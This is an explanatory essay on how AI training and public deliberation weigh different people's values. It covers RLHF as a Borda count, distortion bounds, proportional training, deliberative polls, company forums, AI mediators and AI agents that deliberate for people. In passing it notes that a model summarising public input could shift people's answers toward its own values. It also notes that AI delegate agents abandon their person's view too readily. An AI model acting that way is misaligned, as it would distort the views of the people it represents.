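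Baum suggests three grounds for calling a manipulation bad: an existing democratic process forbids it, it worsens the choice of whom to count or how to measure and combine their values, or an independent ethical theory condemns it. The second ground rules out loaded questions, because they measure people's values badly. It doesn't clearly rule out forced assimilation, since the AI can measure the new values accurately. If the government has made forced assimilation legal, the only remaining ground for calling it bad is an independent ethical theory.

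The AI could instead ask whether people approve of how they came to hold their values once they know the full story. This would catch many frauds, because people usually resent being tricked. But thorough indoctrination teaches people to be grateful for it, so they might still approve.

### Whether extrapolation removes the reason to lie

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doesn't rely on what people say they want, so if it works well, person 2 gains nothing by giving B a false rating. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because there are no ballots to falsify. Lies that rely on false beliefs would lose much of their effect, since extrapolation corrects mistakes of fact.

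But the AI still needs evidence about what people are like, which must come from their words, behaviour or brains. A superintelligence might be very hard to fool, but a weaker system that tried to extrapolate from people's chat histories would give them a reason to misrepresent themselves for years.

Even a perfect extrapolation would leave people with a reason to change their own values. If person 2 can learn to find B truly unbearable, the AI will choose C even though person 2 hasn't lied. A movement could raise its children to see every compromise as a betrayal, and if that attitude survived reflection, the children would get more of what they want than people who had learned to be content with second best. People could also gain influence by copying themselves or killing opponents.

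Extrapolation also makes the designers a more attractive target, because the result depends heavily on how they set it up. Someone who would once have had to deceive millions of voters might need to bribe or mislead only a few engineers.

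## How much weight each person gets in current AI training

Today's chatbots first learn from a huge amount of text. Their developers then commonly train them on people's judgments of their answers (RLHF), without extrapolating anyone's wishes. This can give people very unequal weights, even if nobody meant it to.

### From a judgment to a chatbot's behaviour

RLHF usually works like this:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as a request for feedback on a poem.
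2. The model writes two answers to each prompt.
3. A labeller picks the better answer.
4. The developer trains a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score, to predict the labellers' choices.
5. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The reward model normally assumes that the chance of a labeller choosing answer A over answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

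$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

Standard training gives every comparison the same weight, regardless of who made it. Someone who labels 1,000 pairs therefore counts ten times as much as someone who labels 100. If one person labels 1,000 pairs and nine others label 100 each, the first person has 53% of the weight. People who label nothing have no weight, even if they use the chatbot every day.

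Weights can also differ by subject. If only doctors label medical prompts, they alone shape the medical answers. That makes sense for questions about drug doses, but less so for questions about assisted dying.

A developer could equalise the weights within the pool of labellers by asking everyone for the same number of labels on each subject, or by giving less weight to each label from people who did more. The second method requires a record of who made each label. Neither method gives any weight to people outside the pool.

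### Who the labellers are

For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about forty contractors. If they had stood in for all of humanity, each would have represented about 200 million people.

Some research datasets draw on many more people. Wojtowicz and colleagues use one called Community Alignment, which has over 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people. It covers only five countries, though, and it doesn't show whom AI companies hire.

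Developers can also have an AI model do the labelling, guided by a written list of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody still has to combine people's views into the principles. The weight then shifts from those who compare answers to those who write the principles, and to whoever decides what happens when two principles conflict.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

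Suppose 100 people with equal weight compare three kinds of feedback on a poem: blunt, gentle and long.

| Labellers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Blunt | Gentle | Long |
| 35 | Gentle | Long | Blunt |
| 10 | Long | Blunt | Gentle |
| 5 | Gentle | Blunt | Long |

Blunt beats gentle by 60 to 40 and long by 55 to 45, so it would win a majority vote against either. But gentle beats long by 90 to 10, which raises its average win rate to 65%, compared with 57.5% for blunt, so the reward model gives gentle the highest score.

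This is an example of the general result that standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda score, the share of comparisons each one wins. Halpern and colleagues prove this under idealised conditions. Their proof considers one prompt at a time and assumes unlimited comparisons between independently drawn answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.

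Let $b(y)$ be the share of comparisons that answer $y$ wins against a randomly drawn answer $z$. If the reward model predicts too few wins for $y$, raising its score $r(y)$ fits the data better, and if it predicts too many, lowering the score does. Training therefore stops when the predicted share equals the real one:

$$b(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}.$$

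The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because they use the same parameters for all answers to all prompts. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can score B above A even if every labeller prefers A. Training gets that pair wrong because getting it right might worsen the predictions for many other pairs. Unanimous agreement is rare in practice, but when it occurs, every standard voting rule would rank A above B.

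The final step of training can make a chatbot almost always give the answer that a slim majority of labellers prefer. Suppose 51% of labellers prefer A to B, so A scores only 0.04 higher, and the chatbot initially writes each answer half the time. If training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{t\,r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $t$ measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores, the chatbot writes A 51% of the time at $t = 1$ and 98% of the time at $t = 100$.

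### Majority votes and near-duplicates

Many developers treat disagreement as noise and replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training the reward model. A win by 60 to 40 then counts the same as one by 90 to 10. The reward model now ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Blunt wins both of its contests, so it replaces gentle as the highest-scoring answer. The 40 people who preferred gentle to blunt no longer affect how those two compare.

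Without that step, near-duplicates can change the result, as they did for the car speeds under the Borda count. Language models often produce near-duplicates by rewording the same answer. Suppose there are nine versions of the gentle feedback, and labellers split evenly between any two of them. Blunt is now compared with a gentle answer nine times out of ten and wins 59.5% of its comparisons overall. Each gentle answer is compared mostly with other gentle answers and wins only 53%. Blunt therefore gets the highest score, even though the labellers' preferences haven't changed.

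Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It works only as well as the developer's measure of closeness. For example, a measure based on wording could treat "Tell your boss" and "Don't tell your boss" as close neighbours, even though they give opposite advice.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Comparisons also hide how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this can cost. They define a training method's distortion as the largest possible value, over all populations of users, of

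$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the method}}.$$

A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had. Each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and all users count equally in the average. Users sometimes pick the answer they like less, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the one they like more. If someone choosing between the best and worst possible answers would pick the worst 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

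Some loss is unavoidable when each user makes only one comparison. Suppose 1% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while the other 99% get nothing from A and 0.0043 from each of the others. When A is one of the options, the minority nearly always picks it, and the majority, being almost indifferent, picks the other answer slightly more than half the time. With $\beta = 4.6$, every pair of answers splits 50–50, so no rule can use the comparisons to distinguish A from the rest. Yet A's average utility is 0.01, about 2.3 times that of any other answer.

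Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds, approximately for large $\beta$.

| Method | If the model may change freely | If it must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least $\beta/2$ | At least $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | At least $\beta$, at most on the order of $\beta^2$ | Grows at least exponentially with $\beta$ |

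Nash learning from human feedback trains a model so that no rival would beat its answers more than half the time, which amounts to a maximal lottery if the model may change freely. Its exact bound is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

or about 2.34 at $\beta = 4.6$, so users get at least 43% of the best achievable average. If the model may change freely, the upper bound for RLHF is the square of this, about 5.5.

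RLHF does much worse when the model has to stay close to its original behavior. Suppose most comparisons involve answer C, but the original model almost never writes C, so training can only shift it between A and B. For 96% of users, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.22 and B is worth 0. The other 4% value B at 1 and the other answers at 0. With $\beta = 4.6$, B beats C in 4.9% of their comparisons because of the minority, while A beats C in 4.6%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although B's average utility is 0.04 and A's is 0.21. If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently, there is no limit to how badly RLHF can do.

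These are worst cases, built to make the methods fail. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does better when the compared answers come from the original model, a condition that would rule out this example. Low distortion also doesn't guarantee anything for minorities. In the poem example, Nash learning produces a model that always gives blunt feedback, because a majority prefers it to each alternative.

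### Asking a random labeller

Wojtowicz and colleagues look at what a trained model does for each person, instead of only the average. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as caution and brevity. For a question $z$ with two possible answers, let $\alpha_z$ list the differences between the answers' features, and let $p_z$ be the chance that the model picks the first. The model's impact is

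$$\psi = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \alpha_z\left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If $\theta_n$ lists how much person $n$ cares about each feature, that person's welfare, relative to a model that tosses a coin, is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$. The model's impact $\psi$, a single list of numbers, therefore determines its effect on everyone's welfare. Any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, at least as a limit, so finding the best impact is a standard linear optimisation problem.

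Suppose half of a chatbot's questions offer a choice between a cautious and a bold answer, and the other half between a short and a long one. Ann values caution at 6 and brevity at 1. Bob values caution at −4 and brevity at 2.

| Rule | Cautious answers | Short answers | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always | Always | 1.75 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| Random labeller | Half the time | Always | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
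| Highest total with nobody below 0 | 75% of the time | Always | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers prove that RLHF has the same effect as answering each question by picking a random labeller from those who judged it and making the choice that labeller would make. If labellers always choose what they prefer and have the same weight on every question, this is a random dictatorship. The proof assumes that the questions people ask the chatbot match those in training.

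This is consistent with the Borda result, under which a model can end up always giving the same answer, because the outcome depends on how strongly the developer trains the model towards high scores. A model that reproduces the labellers' choice probabilities gives an answer with 60% support 60% of the time. A model trained strongly towards high scores nearly always gives the answer with the most wins. Developers can therefore change how much influence a minority has without changing anybody's weight in the data.

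Labellers can also gain weight by exaggerating their preferences. Someone who slightly prefers short answers might honestly pick them 60% of the time, but would get more of what they want by picking them every time. Once everybody does this, or has firm preferences to begin with, nobody can gain more weight by exaggerating.

A developer can avoid the problem by holding a separate vote on each question and counting only which side each person is on. Each question has two answers, and a vote on one question doesn't affect the others, so nobody gains by lying. This works for majority vote and for any other rule under which extra support never hurts an answer. It also works if the model gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes. A single trained model can at least approximate this, without a separate copy for each person.

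The drawback is that strong preferences no longer count for more than weak ones, and in theory the resulting loss has no limit. The table shows the loss in the four sets of real choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues compared, including choices by 2,387 people from Community Alignment who had each made at least 20 comparisons.

| Choices about | Majority's average lead | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
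|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Who receives donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Whom a car should spare in a crash | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss is smallest where people agree most. The food data came from only 19 people, so that row is less reliable. All four rows also depend on treating consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, so someone who answers carelessly counts for less.

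### Harm floors

Maximizing total welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some of the 2,387 people worse off than coin tosses would have. A harm floor, which sets a minimum welfare for each person, prevents this. In the example, a floor of 0 makes the chatbot choose the cautious answer 75% of the time instead of always. Bob is no longer harmed, and total welfare falls from 1.25 to 1.

The floor has the same effect as counting Bob one and a half times in the sum. To guarantee everyone the same minimum, the developer therefore has to weight people unequally.

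In Community Alignment, higher floors lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people who were hard to protect. Leaving one of them out of the data made everyone else better off. This gives a developer who reports only average satisfaction a reason to leave such people out.

### Proportional training

Another remedy is to have the chatbot give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, estimate these shares without knowing who made which comparison. Anyone who ranks gentle feedback first picks it in every comparison. Only 40% pick gentle over blunt, so at most 40% of people can rank gentle first. The same reasoning gives limits of 55% for blunt and 10% for long. The chatbot then gives each answer in proportion to its limit.

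| Method | Blunt | Gentle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, pushed hard | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| RLHF on majority-vote labels, pushed hard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional training | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| People's actual first choices | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The estimate isn't always this close, because different populations can produce identical comparison data. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ answers, no method that uses only such data can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share, which is a tenth when there are 20 answers.

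They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF recommended films that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, but it gave some groups' favourites no chance of being recommended. The most proportional version of the method gave even the worst-served group 49% of its share, but people preferred its recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time. Developers can adjust the method to get results in between. At one such setting, a group that lied about its rankings raised its favourite film's chance by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 under RLHF. The worst-case guarantee is much weaker, since a group with 10% of the population might still get its favourite recommended up to 55% of the time.

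The method needs about as much computing as RLHF and more than DPO. It uses only people's first choices, so it can miss a compromise that everyone likes second best. Proportionality makes sense for films and the tone of feedback, but not for facts. If a tenth of the population believes that a vaccine is poisonous, the chatbot shouldn't say so a tenth of the time.

### Several reward models and personalisation

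Developers can also train several reward models, one for each group of labellers with similar views. The chatbot can then show several answers side by side, write a statement that the groups might all accept, or use the model that best fits the user. This keeps disagreements visible, but each model learns from less data, and someone has to decide how to divide the labellers into groups. If the chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, the developer also has to decide how much weight each group gets. Training it to satisfy the least happy group, as some researchers propose, could give a group of ten as much influence as a group of a thousand.

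Personalisation goes further and gives each user their own reward model. Few users provide enough comparisons to train one from scratch, so developers usually learn a small set of common tastes from everybody and estimate each user's mix of them from a few choices. Halpern and colleagues note concerns that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, which have led to calls for limits on it.

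For many requests, personalisation makes weights unnecessary. Each of the 100 people can get the kind of feedback they prefer on a poem, and nobody loses because someone else prefers another kind. The same goes for answer length and vegetarian recipes.

Following each user's own preferences can't settle a decision that affects other people. A hospital's AI can't give the same kidney to two patients, and a self-driving car that suits an impatient passenger may endanger cyclists. A chatbot that helps a user write a convincing scam harms the victim. Even private answers that look harmless can cause harm collectively, for example if millions of people get political news that flatters their own side. If the AI follows only its user in such cases, it gives no weight to anyone else affected.

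## What deliberative polls and public assemblies offer

An AI company could give some weight to people who never use its products by picking a few of them at random and asking what the AI should do. Most of them probably won't have thought much about it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both main American parties think the public should decide AI's future, not Silicon Valley billionaires. But the 1,502 voters in that September poll ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

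A deliberative poll gives a random sample of people the time and information to form an opinion. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed it in 1988 as a way to learn what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has a similar aim. Unlike CEV, a deliberative poll informs actual people, so nobody has to predict their conclusions, but the participants have only a few days to study and discuss the issue.

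### How a deliberative poll works

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey their opinions.
2. They give the same survey to a control group, which won't take part in the discussions.
3. Participants read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers from different sides check it for balance.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator tries to bring everyone in and gives no opinions.
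5. Each group chooses questions, which a panel of experts who disagree with each other answers in front of everyone.
6. Participants fill in the first survey again, in private.
7. The organisers compare the participants' change of opinion with the control group's.

Suppose support for a law rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 43% in the control group. The news that week may explain 3 points of the participants' rise, and the deliberation would then explain the other 12.

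Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach agreement, and they don't see each other's final answers, so they are under less pressure to go along with the group. A citizens' assembly also selects its members by lottery, but it usually meets for longer and ends with a vote on recommendations.

### An equal chance instead of an equal vote

If organisers draw 1,000 people from the world's 8.2 billion, each person has one chance in 8.2 million of taking part. Anyone they pick then has a thousandth of the say. On average, each person's share is

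$$\frac{1{,}000}{8.2\text{ billion}} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{8.2\text{ billion}},$$

the same as in a vote of all humanity. Random dictatorship is the extreme case, with a sample of one.

Sample size matters most for small groups and close decisions. A group that makes up 0.5% of the population has about a 61% chance ($0.995^{100}$) of being missing from a sample of 100.

| People in the sample | Chance that a 0.5% group is missing | Chance that a 52–48 majority comes out as a minority |
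|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 48% |
| 100 | 61% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Even a sample of 1,000 would include only about five members of the 0.5% group. If the organisers split participants into tables of ten, most tables would have no one from the group, so most participants would never hear from its members directly.

These figures assume that everyone who is invited accepts, but most people don't. Suppose half a country's adults have degrees, and 8% of graduates and 2% of everyone else accept an invitation. The organisers get 400 graduates and 100 others from 10,000 invitations. They can pick 50 from each group to form a balanced assembly of 100. Each group then has the right number of seats, but the 100 non-graduates who accepted may be quite unlike the 4,900 who didn't. They may have more free time or trust institutions more, for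 example.

Balancing several traits at once can also make the lottery unfair to volunteers. Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a widely used selection method gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. They designed a replacement that makes volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow, though it can't help people who never volunteer.

### How much discussion changes opinions

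Participants sometimes change their views a lot. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend event called America in One Room. The share of Republican participants who thought undocumented immigrants should have to go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% before the event to 40% after it. Democrats became less supportive of some of their party's most ambitious spending plans, and supporters of the two parties came to dislike each other less.

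Discussion can also push people apart. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and members of each group came to agree more with one another.

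The Colorado groups were like-minded and had no balanced briefing or panel of experts, which probably explains much of the difference. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues later looked for distortions in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. They found that groups didn't regularly move towards the nearest extreme and, if anything, became slightly more moderate.

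This is fairly good evidence that a well-run poll doesn't polarise people. It can't show that they end up closer to the truth, or to what they would think after a year of study. A briefing that left out the best argument for one side could also produce a large shift toward moderate but mistaken views.

### Unequal influence inside a group

Everyone's final answers count equally, but some participants may have had much more influence on what the others answered. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion favours people who already have status and know how to sound reasonable. Participants may not listen to someone who speaks from personal experience, or with anger, even if that person is right.

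Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) found a gap in speaking time between men and women in experiments with groups of five. When women were a minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke for less than three quarters as long as the men. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously. So the rule for combining votes can affect how much people speak before the vote, probably because a majority that needs everyone's consent has more reason to listen.

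Luskin and colleagues also found no regular tendency for groups to move towards the opinions of their more advantaged members. This partly answers Sanders, at least for groups with trained moderators. But an average over thousands of discussions can hide individual groups in which one confident person persuaded everybody else.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different objection, which is that participants who have studied an issue no longer think like the public they came from. If 60% of an assembly supports a rule that 60% of the public opposes, following the assembly requires the public to defer to people it didn't choose and can't vote out. A supporter of assemblies can reply that the public would agree if it had the same opportunity to study the issue. Supporters of CEV make the same argument, and in both cases a person who still disagrees can't easily contest it.

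### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's principles. In the experiment, known as Collective Constitutional AI, participants proposed principles on an online platform and voted on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, but didn't discuss anything face to face.

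The platform sorts people into camps with similar voting records and scores each principle by roughly multiplying the camps' approval rates. If 90% of an 800-person camp and 30% of a 200-person camp approve of one principle, and 65% of each camp approve of another, a plain vote favours the first by 78% to 65%. Multiplying favours the second, by 0.42 to 0.27. This protects the smaller camp, but when both camps approve of a principle at the same rate, one more supporter in the smaller camp raises the score four times as much as one more in the larger. The rule therefore didn't give equal weight to the people Anthropic had recruited to represent the public equally.

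Anthropic trained a research model on the result. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore thinks Anthropic has shown that public input works and lacks only the will to use it.

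Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, have held forums closer to his method. The first, in 2022, asked nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes the second, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Another forum on AI followed in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI* finds that participants in both AI forums were open to many uses of chatbots as long as they were told what was going on.

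Other companies have since joined in. In November 2025, a forum involving Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft had 503 people from the United States and India discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent protected their privacy and had to get approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing, for example from their location or language.

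The companies welcomed the results. Cohere's chief AI officer said they showed the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Meta's account of the forum lists the findings but no product that Meta changed in response. The participants' influence would be easier to judge if they had asked for something expensive that the companies didn't already want to do.

In 2025 OpenAI ran a survey without deliberation, in which about 1,000 people from many countries ranked possible answers to requests that involve value judgments. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, and the two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, it changed some of its rules and declined to change others. For example, it kept its restrictions on political messages tailored to particular people, citing the risk of mass targeting. That may well be the right decision, but it means that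 the participants could only advise the company. In 2023 OpenAI had funded ten teams to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

The Stanford lab announced another industry forum for later in 2026, with more companies taking part. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports plans to make its Global Dialogues, which ask people in many countries about AI, permanent in 2026. In an earlier round, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28% thought an AI should override rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

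### When a government asks

Lawmakers can turn an assembly's conclusions into rules that bind companies. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on proposals from Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A sample of 52 can detect a large shift in Colorado opinion, but it is far too small to reveal much about minorities in the state.

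Taiwan went further in 2024, when deepfake advertisements impersonating well-known people were spreading online. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do, and chose 447 of the people who replied for a representative assembly. Tang, Taiwan's digital minister when the project began, says they met online in groups of ten. An idea went forward only if its supporters could convince the others in their group.

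An AI system then combined the proposals from 44 rooms into one package. By Tang's account, 85% of the assembly agreed with it and the other 15% could live with it. Parties across the legislature backed new rules, and within a year impersonation advertisements fell by 94%. The rules presumably caused much of that fall, but legislators might have passed similar ones without an assembly. Still, participants could point to a law that followed from what they said, which participants in the company forums can't easily do.

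Scam advertisements are also an unusually easy subject, because nearly everyone wants fewer of them. An assembly on whether AI should care about hens would be much less likely to end with 15% who could live with the result.

### AI as a mediator

Running thousands of discussion groups takes many moderators, so researchers have tried using AI for some of the work. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that the better argument should prevail over coercion and bargaining power. It works like this:

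1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model writes several possible statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements.
4. A voting rule based on majority comparisons combines the predicted rankings and picks one statement.
5. People criticise it, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms included.

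In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also tended to agree more afterwards. The margin is small, but a machine can serve many groups at once.

The Habermas Machine gives each person's ranking equal weight, but a model predicts those rankings. If the model predicts less accurately for people with unusual opinions than for people with common ones, people with unusual opinions have less real influence. People can correct a bad prediction at the criticism stage if they notice it and are willing to write more.

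### AI as a representative

In a newer approach, AI agents debate in place of the people they represent. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) call this AI-delegated deliberation in *Habermolt*. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent interviews a person, then argues for their views in a discussion with other people's agents while another AI drafts the policy.

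The researchers first ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people. Each group had to divide a budget between four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. They measured a person's influence by how close the final budget came to what that person wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left|p_j - g_j\right|,$$

where $p_j$ is the percentage the person wanted for priority $j$ and $g_j$ is what the group gave it. If someone wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the similarity is 80.

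People got more of what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state exact percentages. Exaggerating the percentages also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents had more influence if they spoke later, or if they were based on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. Telling an agent to argue with logic instead of personal stories made no significant difference.

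Every agent sent one message per round, so by one measure they all had an equal voice. But a user who writes good prompts, or can pay for a better model, would still have more influence. Once others learned that long-winded, stubborn agents have more sway, they would tell their own agents to act that way too, and the discussions might get worse for everybody. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget, but nobody has tested whether that would equalise influence.

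In a second experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting such a budget, in random order. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining in, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. On this measure, sending an agent closed about half of the gap between the single AI and joining in. It closed 68% of the gap on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on a questionnaire about fairness.

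None of the 746 participants discussed anything with another human, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with an ordinary assembly. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". 80% were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the process.

People who sent an agent also changed their own budgets less, by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for people who joined in. The difference is small, perhaps because the discussions were short. But if deliberation is meant to let people hear each other's reasons, sending an agent to listen in their place defeats part of that purpose. In an essay for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object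 more broadly to simulations that replace citizens' participation with an algorithm's version of their voice.

AI agents may also give in too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used AI agents to replay 500 recorded group discussions of a logic puzzle, with each agent starting from one person's original answer. For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked at the 45 groups in which every human had spoken. Of these, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% or 96% of the AI groups, depending on the model.

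Agreement can be a good sign on a logic puzzle, and the AI groups improved their answers more often than the human groups. But if an agent abandons its person's view on a question of values after hearing a few arguments, that person loses their vote. Anthis and colleagues saw something similar when their agents drafted written policies. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to budgets because those forced a conflict.

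### Proposals for a global assembly

None of these exercises covers all of humanity. In 2023, Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang argued for governing AI through randomly chosen citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore's plan from August 2026 has three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and shouldn't do, and produce a draft within months. People from around the world would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global citizens' assembly, which could approve, change or replace the draft.

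The first stage would reach an enormous number of people, but only those who use the chatbots. Landemore accepts that this would limit its legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected those documents. That precedent supports revising the draft later, but it is less reassuring if a powerful AI acts on the draft before anyone can revise it. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. A model that summarised a billion answers could shift them all towards its own values.

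In September, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a global assembly help slow the race between AI developers. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed that progress should be slower, but neither company can safely slow down alone. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave for a hare because the others might leave too.

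Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 3, and slowing down while its rivals race is worth nothing. The company does better by slowing down if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the others will too. So it needs only some assurance about the others, not a world government to force it. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires outside inspectors and a witness that all sides find credible. They suggest that the witness be an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

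This works only if a shared slowdown is each company's favourite outcome. If racing while the others slow down is worth 12 to a company, it will race even if it fully trusts them, and a credible witness makes racing more tempting. Some of the people who build AI may well value racing that highly, since the winner could end up with far more than an equal share of control.

The Citizens' Track is a campaign to give the public a regular role in international talks on AI. Its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), came out on 6 July, as the United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the track would combine deliberation organised from the top with assemblies that communities run themselves, joined by a "docking point". By September,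 Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops to design a toolkit for these community assemblies. Anyone can start one, which brings in people whom a lottery would miss, but places with more volunteers would hold more assemblies. The docking point would therefore need a rule for how much each assembly counts.

### Mandate, agenda and sampling

A global assembly would have no obvious authority over anyone. Landemore compares the document it might produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces the Declaration, but governments damage their reputations by ignoring it. She admits that many signatories violate it daily. The assembly's effect might be stronger if governments agreed in advance to respond publicly to each recommendation, or if companies made their access to chips depend on doing so. But the assembly is supposed to check the power of the same governments and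 companies that could make these promises.

Whoever sets the agenda also has a lot of influence. A company can ask whether its AI agents should request approval before a purchase, and never ask whether it should build the agents at all. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests some questions that suit an assembly. Participants could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an AI emergency, when there would be no time to deliberate, and review afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. Both tasks are about what people find acceptable and don't require participants to predict what the technology will do.

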